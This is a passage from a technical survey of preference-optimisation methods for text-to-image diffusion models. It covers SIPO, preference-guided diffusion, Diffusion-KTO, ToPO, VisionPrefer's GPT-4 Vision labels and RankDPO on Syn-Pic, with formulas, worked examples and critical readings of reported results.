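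DDSPO replaces labels from people or scorers with the assumption that the full prompt gives the better result. With 200,000 prompts, it raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 42.5 to 50.5. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO reached 48.4 on the same artificial pairs, so about three quarters of the gain came from the pairs and the rest from the stepwise targets. However, FID, measured against ordinary photographs, worsened from 13.1 to 16.4 with DDSPO and to 18.0 with Diffusion-DPO.

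Deleting words can teach a model to follow prompts, but not what people find attractive. To improve visual quality, the researchers had a language model rewrite each prompt to make the picture uglier. The resulting SDXL model got a PickScore of 22.70, slightly above the 22.61 of Diffusion-DPO trained on the Pick-a-Pic choices. If this method can match training on hundreds of thousands of human choices, either the Diffusion-DPO loss extracts little from those choices or PickScore can't detect what they add.

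### When both images get worse

The worked example showed that the loss can fall while the winner's denoising error rises, provided the loser's error rises faster. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, found this when training SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic. They tracked each image's implicit reward, which rises as the model gets better at denoising the image relative to the reference model. Under Diffusion-DPO, the rewards of both winners and losers fell.

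They traced much of the instability to nearly clean images. For each denoising step, they computed an importance weight w, the probability the trained model gives that step divided by the probability the forward noising process implies. It fell below 0.9 only at about the first 63 of 1,000 time steps, where there is very little noise. Leaving those steps out widened the gap between winners and losers, but both rewards still fell. With the weights applied as well, the winners' reward rose and the losers' fell, as intended. (The paper calls these low-noise steps "early", while the work on timestep weighting uses that word for the noisy steps where generation begins. The two findings agree, since both shift training away from nearly clean images.)

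The final SIPO loss multiplies the Diffusion-DPO logit by a clipped weight:

L = −log σ( w̃ × logit ), with w̃ = clip(1/w, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)

The weight w̃ is the larger of the values for the winner and the loser, and clipping limits how much any step can be scaled up or down. The formula does not rule out a rise in the winner's error, so the only evidence that SIPO prevents one is experimental.

On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, SIPO gave SD1.5 a PickScore of 21.68, against 20.97 for Diffusion-DPO. A simpler version that only clipped and masked the unreliable steps reached 21.57, so the final reweighting added little. SIPO's ImageReward score was almost the same as Diffusion-DPO's (0.305 against 0.299). The clearest benefit was in long training runs. After 1,000 steps on a video model, Diffusion-DPO's score on an automatic video benchmark had fallen from 80.9 to 67.3, while SIPO's had risen to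 81.7.

Yang and colleagues also trained SD1.5 on 700,000 images from much stronger generators, such as Flux and DALL·E 3, with preference labels from humans. Diffusion-DPO made the model worse. SIPO's weights prevented this but did not clearly improve the model, so even a large set of human labels can be nearly useless when the images are much better than the model being trained can produce.

Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by moving the comparison from training to sampling. Their first method, preference-guided diffusion (PGD), treats a Diffusion-DPO model the way classifier-free guidance treats the prediction with a prompt:

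ε = ε_ref + g (ε_tuned − ε_ref)

A guidance weight g of 1 gives the tuned model's own prediction, and a larger g amplifies whatever the tuning changed. The tuned model therefore needs only light training, which gives it less time to overfit.

The second method, contrastive PGD, drops the DPO loss altogether. The developers fine-tune one copy of the model on winners and another on losers, both with the ordinary denoising loss, and combine them while sampling:

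ε = ε_ref + g (ε_winners − ε_losers)

If the reference predicts 0.50 for some pixel, the winners' copy 0.48 and the losers' copy 0.53, then g = 2 gives 0.50 + 2 × (−0.05) = 0.40. Each copy learns to denoise its own images well, so training does not reward denoising the winner worse in order to denoise the loser worse. Anything both copies learned, such as the general look of Pick-a-Pic images, cancels in the subtraction.

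Six scorers compared the results with plain SDXL on 2,056 prompts from two test lists. The average win rate was 65.2% for the released Diffusion-DPO model, 70.3% for PGD and 70.8% for the contrastive version. On SD1.5, only the contrastive version improved on Diffusion-DPO, with 68.8% against 63.8%. Images improved up to a guidance weight of about 6 and worsened above that. PGD doubles image generation time because two networks must run at every step, though the team showed that a single network can learn to imitate the combined prediction.

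### One mark per image

Contrastive PGD needs a set of good images and a set of bad ones, but not matched pairs. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* that marking single images as good or bad could replace pairs. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, maximises σ( m × (β log(p_θ/p_ref) − Q) ) at each denoising step, where m is +1 for a good image and −1 for a bad one, and Q is a baseline estimated from other images in the batch. Annotators would only have to like or dislike one picture at a time, which many websites already let their users do. The S-shaped σ also limits the damage from wrong marks, because a wrong mark affects training no more strongly than the correct one would, unlike a wrong label in Diffusion-DPO. The researchers split up the Pick-a-Pic pairs for training, counting an image as good if anyone had ever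 preferred it and as bad otherwise, which gave 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones. In their user study, people preferred the resulting SD1.5 model's images to Diffusion-DPO's 69% of the time. However, the study doesn't show how well real likes and dislikes would work, because the marks still came from comparisons. A fine image that lost to a better one could count as bad, even though someone judging it alone might well have liked it.

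### Flow models and the noise behind each image

Newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium use rectified flow, a form of flow matching in which the path from image to noise is a straight line. With t now running from 0 to 1 and x_1 standing for pure noise,

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1

The velocity along this line is x_1 − x_0, so the denoising error becomes a velocity error:

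‖(x_1 − x_0) − v_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

where v_θ is the network's predicted velocity. Putting this in place of each of the four denoising errors gives Diffusion-DPO for flow models, and many developers stop there.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, argue that this training ignores the path that produced each image. A flow model's sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise, so each image comes from its starting noise by a nearly straight path. Ordinary training draws fresh noise, which puts the noisy image on a line the model never followed to make that picture. Suppose a pixel ended at 0.5 and its starting noise was −1. Halfway along the real path, its value was about −0.25 and its velocity about −1.5. If training draws a fresh noise of +1 instead, the halfway value is 0.75 and the target velocity is +0.5,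 the opposite sign. Training then applies the preference label to this second path, although the labelled image came from the first.

Their remedy is to save the starting noise along with each image and use it in the formula above. The error from approximating the path has two parts, one from choosing the wrong starting noise and one from misplacing the points in between. Saving the noise removes the first, and the second should be small if the path is nearly straight. The saved noise matches its image most closely at the start of training, since the updated model may no longer turn that noise into that image. Saving the noise also makes Inversion-DPO's backward sampling unnecessary.

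This affects who supplies the labels, because Pick-a-Pic and similar datasets contain only finished images. Developers have to generate new images with the model they want to train, and nobody has labelled those. Lu and colleagues generated two images for each of 20,000 prompts and used HPSv2.1 scores to choose the winner. They also adjusted β according to the score gap, using a lower value for very small gaps, and relaxed it further as training went on.

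On FLUX.1-dev, the median HPSv2.1 score was 30.84 with Diffusion-DPO, 31.08 with saved noise, and 31.71 with saved noise and the changing β. The labels again came from the same scorer used for evaluation, but PickScore also rose, from 22.97 to 23.19. Training took 35 GPU-hours, compared with 422 for Diffusion-DPO. In a study where ten people each judged 20 pairs, the new model won 56% of the votes overall, 72% for visual appeal and 52% for matching the prompt. With 200 votes, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so only the result for visual appeal is convincing.

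### From whole images to words

All these methods still apply each label evenly across the whole image. For the prompt "a robot with black visor and number 42 on its chest", one image may win only because its digits are legible, yet the update also favours its background, pose and lighting. *ToPO*, from September 2026, tries to identify which parts of a pair matter without more information from annotators.

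The method adds the same noise to both images and runs the frozen reference model on them at four noise levels. Wherever its denoising errors on the two images differ most, ToPO assigns a larger weight, both by location and by time step. These differences include many things the prompt never mentioned. ToPO therefore also uses the network's cross-attention, the part that links each word of the prompt to regions of the image. A word gets a high score if the errors differ strongly in its regions, and those regions then get more weight. The loss becomes

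L = −log σ( β w(t) [ d_w − d_l ] ), where d = average over locations s of W(s) × (reference error at s − model error at s)

Here d_w and d_l are the values of d for the winner and the loser, W(s) is the weight of location s, and w(t) is the weight of time step t. A smaller extra term compares the model's predictions for both images with its prediction for a blend of the two.

The human label still determines which image the update favours, and the weights determine where it has most effect. The weights remain a guess, because a large difference in the reference model's errors doesn't show what the user cared about. In a controlled test, words for the colour, shape or texture that differed between two images received 26% to 40% more weight than comparable words, so the method can at least find a known difference.

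In a blind study on SDXL with 16 people and 300 prompts, ToPO's images won 63.3% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO overall, 70.7% for visual appeal and 65.3% for faithfulness to the prompt. On SD1.5, ToPO scored 0.812 on ImageReward, compared with 0.250 for Diffusion-DPO. Most of that gap existed before ToPO training, because ToPO started from a model already fine-tuned on the preferred images, which scored 0.642.

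The researchers also tested whether the weights need to be at the right locations and steps. SD1.5's PickScore was 21.54 with the weights placed correctly, 21.38 with the same weights shuffled at random, and 21.24 with every location and step weighted equally. Correct placement scored highest, but shuffled weights still beat equal ones, which suggests that placement is not all that matters. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the differences.

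### Which gains people have judged

For still images, the main evidence for the moving reference, timestep weighting, SIPO and both guidance methods comes from automatic scores. SIPO's human rankings covered only video. All of these methods used Pick-a-Pic for training, so PickScore is not an independent check on them. MaPO's results come from scorers and multimodal judges, and DDSPO's from scorers and automatic tests of prompt-following such as GenEval. Among the image models, people voted on Diffusion-KTO, ToPO and the noise-tracked pairs.

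Automatic scores and human votes can differ widely. On SDXL, ToPO's PickScore was 22.270 and Diffusion-DPO's was 22.264. Scores that close predict an almost even split, but people chose ToPO's images 63% of the time.

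## VisionPrefer: labels from GPT-4 Vision

Most of the methods above change the loss and keep the human labels from Pick-a-Pic. In 2024, Wu, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia and two universities used GPT-4 Vision, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images, as the labeller instead. For their paper *Multimodal Large Language Models Make Text-to-Image Generative Models Align Better*, they had it rate hundreds of thousands of generated pictures. The resulting dataset, VisionPrefer, contains 1.2 million preference choices and was the first large test of a multimodal model as an annotator for image generation. Much stronger judges have since replaced GPT-4 Vision, so the accuracy figures below are mainly of historical interest.

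### How the judge rated the images

The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of 1.5 million prompts written by users of image generators. Many of these are full of stock phrases. About 15% name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% include "artstation", the name of an art-sharing site. GPT-4 rewrote the prompts in plain language. For example, it turned a long string about a cyberpunk gorilla skull, two named artists and a "majestic look" into "Neon gorilla skull in a cyberpunk style." The team also removed prompts that a detector flagged as unsafe, then pooled the rewritten prompts with the originals, so many style words stayed in the data.

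Four images were generated for each of the resulting 179,000 prompts, using models picked at random from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and SDXL. The classifier-free guidance weight also varied, between 3 and 12.

GPT-4 Vision saw the four images together and rated each from 1 to 5 on prompt-following, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness, with a separate request for each quality. The instructions described every grade and, for fidelity (whether things have the shape they should), gave examples of errors such as a Spider-Man with more than two legs or a hand without exactly five fingers. GPT-4 Vision also had to write a short reason for each rating. Each image's score was the average of its four ratings, and ranking the images by score gave up to six preference pairs per prompt.

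One published example has a prompt for minimalist summertime architecture:

| Image | Prompt-following | Aesthetics | Fidelity | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Fourth | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 |

The fourth image shows a person sitting by a window, and GPT-4 Vision gave it a lower score for implied nudity. This left it tied overall with the second image, which follows the prompt less well. Someone who didn't mind the pose would probably have picked the fourth. The developers chose to weight the four qualities equally, and that choice decides many close cases like this one.

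The written reasons suggest that the judge didn't keep the qualities apart. The second image lost a fidelity point because it lacked warm summer lighting, which is a failure to follow the prompt. An earlier preprint of the study, *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* by Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), has an example in which two reasons contradict each other. GPT-4 Vision wrote in its reason for the fidelity rating that a toy giraffe is not dancing and has no ballet skirt, but in its reason for the harmlessness rating it described the same giraffe as dancing in a ballet skirt.

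Across the dataset, the ratings for prompt-following were spread almost evenly from 1 to 5, while most images got a 5 for fidelity and for harmlessness. Prompt-following must therefore have affected the order of most pairs more than its one-quarter weight in the average suggests. Wu and colleagues take the high fidelity ratings as a sign that most of the images had no serious distortions. But they also note that diffusion models commonly deform hands and limbs, so GPT-4 Vision may have missed many of the faults.

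Unlike a record of which image won, the reasons can also help to repair images. In one experiment, GPT-4 turned the judge's complaints about 200 low-rated images into editing instructions, and an image-editing model carried them out. Ten participants preferred the edited image more than half the time.

### Time and numbers

The main attraction of GPT-4 Vision was speed. Wu and colleagues labelled the images in about 15 days using two accounts, each limited to roughly 10,000 requests a day. *ImageReward*'s annotators took two months to label about a ninth as many pairs.

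The published numbers are inconsistent, however. Rating 179,000 prompts on four qualities takes 716,000 requests, but two accounts at that limit could make only about 300,000 in 15 days. Six pairs per prompt would give at most 1.07 million choices, fewer than the 1.2 million reported. The preprint is even less consistent, giving 179,000 prompts in one place and 613,000 in another. It also reports 760,000 images, which would be little more than one per prompt at the higher figure. The published version drops the 613,000 figure and gives 716,000 images, which matches four for each of 179,000 prompts. The dataset was certainly large, but its exact size and the labelling time are uncertain.

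### Choosing and prompting the judge

Before relying on GPT-4 Vision, Wu and colleagues compared it with Google's Gemini Pro Vision and the open model LLaVA 1.6-34B. Each model judged pairs from two datasets that people had already labelled, ImageReward's and HPD. GPT-4 Vision agreed with the human labels most often on both, at rates close to or above 70%, and LLaVA was far behind. The team then collected a similar number of labels from each of the other two models and trained a separate scorer on each of the three models' labels. The scorer trained on GPT-4 Vision's labels was the most accurate, followed by the one trained on Gemini's.

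The VisionPrefer paper describes GPT-4 Vision as comparable to qualified human annotators, who agree with each other around 70% of the time. That figure combines two different rates, 65.3% for ImageReward's pairs and 78.1% for HPD's. A judge that agreed with annotators 70% of the time would do better than a typical annotator on ImageReward's pairs and clearly worse on HPD's.

The team also tested two ways of asking GPT-4 Vision for a judgement, using 1,000 samples from ImageReward's dataset and 500 from HPD. In one, it compared two images directly on a given quality and named the better one or declared a tie. In the other, it rated the images on the five-point scale, and the higher rating won. Scoring agreed with people more often on both datasets. One plausible reason is that a written scale applies the same standard to each image, while direct comparison is more prone to biases such as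 favouring the first image. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and it covered only one judge. Scoring can also miss differences, since two images that both deserve a 4 tie even if one is visibly better. Averaging four ratings reduces ties but, as the architecture example shows, doesn't eliminate them.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, made GPT-4 Vision agree with people less often and answer the same question less consistently. The researchers recommend a low temperature for labelling. This removes random errors but not systematic ones.

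Like the Pick-a-Pic users, GPT-4 Vision usually favoured Dreamlike's images over those of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and high guidance over low. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that its preferences resemble people's. It also means that a model trained on GPT-4 Vision's labels instead of people's could still learn the general look of certain generators and settings.

### A scorer trained on the judge's labels

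VP-Score is a preference scorer trained on VisionPrefer. It has the same design as ImageReward and also starts from BLIP, a model built to relate images to text. The table shows how often VP-Score and three scorers trained on human labels pick the image that people picked. It also includes a second version of VP-Score built on CLIP, the base model of HPSv2.

| Scorer | Source of labels | ImageReward's test pairs | HPD v2 test pairs | Pick-a-Pic test pairs |
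|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP-Score | GPT-4 Vision | 66.3% | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| VP-Score built on CLIP | GPT-4 Vision | 65.9% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| ImageReward | People | 65.1% | 74.0% | 61.1% |
| HPSv2 | People | 65.7% | 83.3% | 67.4% |
| PickScore | People | 62.9% | 79.8% | 70.5% |

VP-Score did better than ImageReward on all three tests, even on ImageReward's own pairs. The two models share a design, so the gain must come mostly from the data, but VisionPrefer has about nine times as many choices as ImageReward's dataset, as well as a different labeller. HPSv2 led clearly only on HPD v2, the dataset it was trained on. On the other two tests, the CLIP version of VP-Score was within 0.2 points of HPSv2. VP-Score may have had some advantage on Pick-a-Pic, because three of the four generators behind VisionPrefer's images also supplied images to the Pick-a-Pic app.

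Small gaps in such tables mean little, because papers report different figures for the same model on the same dataset. ImageReward scores 74.0% on HPD v2 in this table but 70.6% in Liu and colleagues' survey. HPSv2 scores 67.4% on Pick-a-Pic here but 63.8% in *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025). Both differences are much larger than VP-Score's 0.6-point lead over HPSv2 on ImageReward's pairs.

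VP-Score also scored slightly above the rates at which human annotators agree with each other (65.3% and 78.1%), but this doesn't make it a better judge than people. *Human Preference Score v2* explains that a scorer trained on many annotators' choices learns their average preference, which can predict an individual's choice better than another individual can. In that paper's comparison against an averaged human ranking, single annotators were still more accurate than HPSv2.

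Scorers trained on human labels have since overtaken VP-Score. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues gathered 1.17 million comparisons, most of them labelled by 9 to 19 annotators each, and trained a scorer on top of the multimodal model Qwen2-VL. It reached 66.8% on ImageReward's pairs, 85.4% on HPD v2 and 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic. Much of that improvement came from the base model. When they trained CLIP on the same human labels, it scored 62.4%, 82.3% and 63.9%, falling below the CLIP version of VP-Score on two of the three tests. At least for training a scorer of that size, GPT-4 Vision's labels were competitive with a human dataset that took far more work to collect.

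### Fewer unsafe images

The VisionPrefer study's clearest result is on safety. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned SD1.5 with ReFL, a method that trains an image model directly to raise a scorer's output. They generated 1,000 images from deliberately unsafe prompts and ran an automatic detector on them. The detector flagged 4.4% of the images from the model tuned with VP-Score, compared with 21.1% for HPSv2 and 22.3% for PickScore.

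To find the cause, they retrained VP-Score without the harmlessness ratings and changed nothing else. The share of flagged images rose to 20.2%, almost the same as with the other two scorers. That increase, about 160 images in 1,000, is far too large to be due to chance. Although most images in the dataset had received a 5 for harmlessness, the lower ratings were enough to change what the model produced.

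People could provide the same ratings, as *ImageReward*'s annotators did. The experiment therefore shows the value of asking about harmlessness, but not that an AI judge rates it better than people do. Since the test prompts asked for unsafe content, the safer model probably also followed them less closely, which is a trade-off many developers would accept.

The same test for the other three qualities was much less convincing. The researchers removed one set of ratings at a time, retrained the scorer and had people compare the results with images from untuned SD1.5 on the quality in question:

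| Ratings removed | Win rate with all ratings | Win rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-following | 58.1% | 56.7% |
| Aesthetics | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| Fidelity | 52.2% | 50.5% |

The three drops in win rate are 8, 11 and 7 fewer wins out of roughly 440 to 540 comparisons. With so few comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of more than two points. All three drops are in the expected direction, but none is large enough to rule out chance, although the paper calls the first one decisive.

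### Judge labels against human labels

The study's most ambitious claim is that training on VisionPrefer works as well as training on human preference data. To test this, Wu and colleagues used D3PO, another version of DPO for diffusion models, to train SD1.5 separately on VisionPrefer, ImageReward's dataset, HPD and Pick-a-Pic. Annotators compared the VisionPrefer model's images with those of each of the other models. The VisionPrefer model won or tied more than 50% of the comparisons with each one, which Wu and colleagues present as proof that it is competitive.

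That is a very low bar. A model that won 20% of comparisons, tied 35% and lost 45% would pass with 55%, despite losing more than twice as often as it won. Its opponent would score 80%. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports a more informative comparison, in which twelve people had to pick one of two images. The images came from two versions of the generator Qwen-Image, trained identically except for the scorer. The version trained with HPSv3++ won 77.5% of the time, against 22.5% for the one trained with HPSv3.

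Wu and colleagues also report how often each model beat untuned SD1.5, which is more useful:

| Training data | Source of labels | DiffusionDB prompts | ImageReward prompts | HPD v2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward's dataset | People | 54.3% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| HPD | People | 57.1% | 55.7% | 54.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | People | 59.4% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| VisionPrefer | GPT-4 Vision | 59.0% | 59.2% | 59.4% |

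VisionPrefer and Pick-a-Pic practically tied over all three sets of prompts, with 736 and 730 wins out of about 1,240 comparisons each. VisionPrefer led the other two datasets by three to five points, a larger but still modest margin.

VisionPrefer and Pick-a-Pic differ in more than their labels, so a tie between them would not show that GPT-4 Vision's labels are as good as human ones. VisionPrefer has three times as many prompts and different images, and its pairs were not collected by keeping the winning picture on screen from round to round, as Pick-a-Pic's were. Better variety could have made up for worse labels, or the labels could have been better and something else worse. Separating these effects would have required training on the same pairs twice, once with human labels and once with GPT-4 Vision's.

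Votes on the VisionPrefer models also partly reflect how well the scorers pick images. Each model made 64 images per prompt, a scorer picked the best three, and annotators ranked those. This selection can matter more than the training. In the experiments for *ImageReward*, choosing the best of 64 images from an untuned model gave a 73% win rate over the baseline on real users' prompts, while ReFL training with the same scorer gave 58%.

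The votes are also in doubt. The preprint and the published paper report identical win counts, even though the preprint mentions three annotators and the published paper ten, and the two give different numbers of test prompts. Neither version includes error bars because, according to the published one, repeating the experiments would have taken too long. The evidence is consistent with GPT-4 Vision's labels being about as useful as Pick-a-Pic's for training SD1.5, but is far from enough to establish that.

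### AGFSync: automatic labels for a model's own images

Four generators made the images in VisionPrefer's pairs, so most did not come from the model being trained. In *AGFSync*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had each model generate its own candidates, which is closer to what the derivation of DPO assumes. GPT-3.5 wrote the 45,800 prompts, and the image model made eight pictures for each. The researchers added a little random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt to make the pictures more varied.

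No large multimodal judge compared the pictures. Instead, Gemini Pro wrote questions about each prompt to which the right answer was always yes, and a smaller model, BLIP-2, answered them by looking at the image. The share of correct answers became the question-answering score. The total score for an image was

S = 0.35 × question-answering score + 0.55 × CLIP score + 0.1 × aesthetic score

with each part on a scale from 0 to 100. The image with the highest total became the winner, the one with the lowest became the loser, and Diffusion-DPO did the rest. In the longer 2024 preprint, An and colleagues explain that time and money kept them from using GPT-4 Vision to write the prompts or questions.

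The weights are somewhat misleading, because CLIP scores vary much less than question-answering scores. If a prompt has ten questions, one more correct answer adds 3.5 points to the total. The CLIP score would have to rise by 6.4 points to add as much, and the average CLIP score for SD1.5 was only 27. The questions therefore probably decided many of the pairs despite their smaller weight.

The tuned models improved on TIFA, a benchmark of 4,000 prompts with questions about the images. SDXL's question-answering score rose from 82.0 to 83.3 and its aesthetic score from 60.9 to 65.2. However, the models that produced these scores, BLIP-2 and an aesthetic model, had also labelled the training pairs, so the gains are not independent evidence. GPT-4 Vision, which was not used for labelling, chose the tuned models' images 62% of the time for SDXL and 68% for SD1.5.

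An and colleagues then asked 58 graduate students to check GPT-4 Vision's verdicts, and the students agreed with its overall preference 78% of the time. But the check covered only nine pairs, too few to draw strong conclusions about the other verdicts. GPT-4 Vision had favoured AGFSync in all nine, so the check could not detect cases where GPT-4 Vision had wrongly preferred the original model.

The researchers also compared AGFSync with supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 attractive images from Midjourney, a commercial generator. On SD1.5, the combined gains were 2.7 points for AGFSync and 2.5 for fine-tuning. On SDXL, they were 5.6 points for AGFSync and only 0.8 for fine-tuning. This fits the Pick-a-Pic experiments, where fine-tuning on good images also helped SD1.5 much more than SDXL.

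A further test on SD1.5 used each type of label separately. Choosing pairs by the question-answering score alone raised that score only from 77.1 to 77.4. Choosing them with PickScore, which was trained on human choices and does not use the questions, raised it to 78.0, and the full AGFSync formula raised it to 78.7. The question-answering labels may have helped less because several of the eight images often tie on that score, which makes the choice of winner partly arbitrary. There are no error margins, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but PickScore was at least as useful here as the question-answering score alone.

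## RankDPO: rankings from models trained on human choices

AGFSync's last experiment used PickScore alone to choose winners and losers. To depend less on any one scorer's quirks, *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, 2024) ranked new images by a vote among five scoring models, then trained SDXL and SD3-Medium (Stable Diffusion 3 Medium) on the rankings. The dataset is called Syn-Pic and the training method RankDPO. Nobody labelled any images for the project, but four of the five scoring models were trained on human choices, so most of the labelling still derives from people. The paper appeared at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2025.

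### Five models rank four images

Karthik and colleagues kept about 58,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2 and discarded its images. For each prompt they made one new image with each of four generators: SDXL, SD3-Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade. This gave 232,000 images.

Five models then scored every image. Four of them, PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2.1 and MPS, are preference scorers trained on human comparisons. The fifth, VQAScore, had no preference training. Its score is the probability that a question-answering model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

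The five scales differ, so a plain average of the scores would depend mostly on whichever model's scores vary the most. Syn-Pic counts wins instead. Each scoring model compares an image with the other three for the same prompt, which makes 15 comparisons per image, and the image's total score is

φ = wins / 15

The image with the highest φ ranks first. A quirk in one scoring model can change an image's φ by at most 3/15, or 0.2. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

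### Where the $50,000 comes from

Karthik and colleagues put the total cost of Syn-Pic at under $205.60 and the cost of labelling Pick-a-Pic v2 at $47,950, or five cents for each of 959,000 preferences. The labelling figure estimates what paid annotators would have cost, since Pick-a-Pic's users were volunteers.

The five-cent rate comes from *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, in which Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) paid it to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For five cents, a worker rated a single image on two five-point scales, one for how real it looked and one for how well it matched the text, rather than comparing two images. The median task took 18 seconds, which works out at $10 an hour. Choosing between two images might take more or less time.

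The $50,000 estimate is rough, and other reasonable assumptions could change it by a factor of about three in either direction. In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023), annotators earned two cents per multiple-choice question, and at that rate 959,000 choices would cost about $19,000. Otani and colleagues had three people rate each image. Three opinions per pair, at five cents each, would cost about $144,000.

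Syn-Pic's $205.60 consists of $185.60 for generating the images and at most $20 for running the five scoring models. Four images make six pairs, so the dataset contains 348,000 pairs at about 0.06 cents each. Pick-a-Pic's figure excludes the cost of generating its images, so it's fairer to compare only the labels, which cost less than 0.006 cents per pair for Syn-Pic and an assumed five cents for Pick-a-Pic, at least 870 times as much. However, the six pairs for each prompt share the same four images, so they carry less information than six separate pairs would. Karthik and colleagues also estimated that using GPT-4o, a multimodal model, as the judge would have cost over $450 just to process the images. That is more than twenty times the cost of the scoring models, but a small fraction of the human estimate.

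The $200 excludes the cost of the human choices used to train the scorers. PickScore was trained on 583,747 choices, and PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward together used about 1.5 million, not counting those used for MPS. At five cents each, the 1.5 million would cost about $76,000, more than the estimate for Pick-a-Pic v2. Developers still save money because the scorers are public and can label any number of datasets.

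Karthik and colleagues argue that human preference datasets quickly become outdated as generators improve. Syn-Pic's method lets a developer replace the images cheaply, but the scorers are harder to replace. PickScore, for instance, was trained on human choices between images from the older generators in the Pick-a-Pic app, and Syn-Pic uses it to rank images by SD3-Medium. If newer generators make new kinds of mistakes, the scorers' training data may not include any human judgements of them.

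### A loss for rankings

Ordinary Diffusion-DPO could train on Syn-Pic's six pairs per prompt, but it would treat them all alike. RankDPO gives more weight to pairs that are far apart in the ranking, especially those that include the top image. For each image i, let s_i be the trained model's denoising error minus the reference model's, so that a lower s_i means more improvement on that image. The loss is

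L = −Σ Δ_ij log σ( −β (s_i − s_j) )

where the sum covers every pair in which image i ranks above image j. The weight of the pair is

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| × |1/D_i − 1/D_j|, with G_i = 2^φ_i − 1 and D_i = log(1 + rank_i)

G is the gain and D is the discount, both taken from discounted cumulative gain, a measure of search results in which the top of the list counts most. The paper's sum is over i > j, but its images are numbered from best to worst. If "i > j" compared those numbers, the model would be trained to favour the worse image in every pair, so it must mean that image i is preferred to image j.

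The weights depend only on the labels, so they stay the same throughout training. The model's ordering affects the loss only through the log σ term, which is large when the model ranks a pair in the wrong order. A pair of images with equal φ has a weight of zero, so it doesn't contribute to the loss.

In the following example, four images have φ values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2:

| Rank | Wins out of 15 | φ | Gain G | 1/D |
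|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.741 | 1.443 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.516 | 0.910 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.320 | 0.721 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.149 | 0.621 |

For the first and last images, the gains differ by 0.592 and the values of 1/D by 0.821, so the weight is about 0.49. For the middle two, the differences are 0.196 and 0.189, so the weight is 0.037. If a pair's logit falls from 1.5 (correct order) to −1.5 (wrong order), the unweighted loss rises by 1.5. The weighted loss rises by 0.73 for the first and last images and by 0.06 for the middle two, a ratio of 13.

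Swapping the first and last images in the full ranking is penalised even more heavily, because it also puts four other pairs in the wrong order. The weights of the five reversed pairs add up to 1.03, 28 times the weight of the single pair reversed by swapping the middle two.

The three pairs that include the top image hold about 85% of the total weight. RankDPO therefore depends much more on whether the scoring models pick the right top image than on how they order the rest.

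*Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* (2026) ranks images without a scorer. It combines users' choices for a prompt into a ranked list and trains the diffusion model to prefer each image to all those below it. The method uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to lists, and outperformed pairwise DPO in the paper's tests.

### Results on SDXL and SD3-Medium

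Karthik and colleagues trained for 400 steps, which took eight A100 GPUs 16 hours. They put the training compute for SDXL at 6 GPU-days, compared with 30 for Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic. Besides GenEval, they used T2I-CompBench, a set of 6,000 prompts about attributes and relations, and DPG-Bench, whose prompts average 67 words. DPG-Bench's main score, DSG, is the percentage of questions about the prompt that a question-answering model answers correctly from the image. Q-Align, a multimodal model trained to rate images, scored visual quality from 0 to 1.

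| Test | SDXL before | SDXL after | SD3-Medium before | SD3-Medium after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| T2I-CompBench, colour | 58.8 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| T2I-CompBench, shape | 46.9 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 63.5 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 53.0 | 69.7 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| T2I-CompBench, spatial relations | 21.3 | 24.5 | 34.3 | 36.5 |
| T2I-CompBench, other relations | 31.2 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
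| T2I-CompBench, complex prompts | 32.4 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 48.7 |
| DPG-Bench, DSG | 74.7 | 79.3 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| DPG-Bench, VQAScore | 84.3 | 87.5 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| DPG-Bench, Q-Align | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

With RankDPO, SDXL became much better at giving objects the right colours and textures. On GenEval, its pass rate rose from 74% to 86% for two objects and from 39% to 46% for counting, but fell from 15% to 14% for relative position. Its overall gain was six points. Li and colleagues measured a gain of only 2.4 points for Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, though the two tests used different set-ups.

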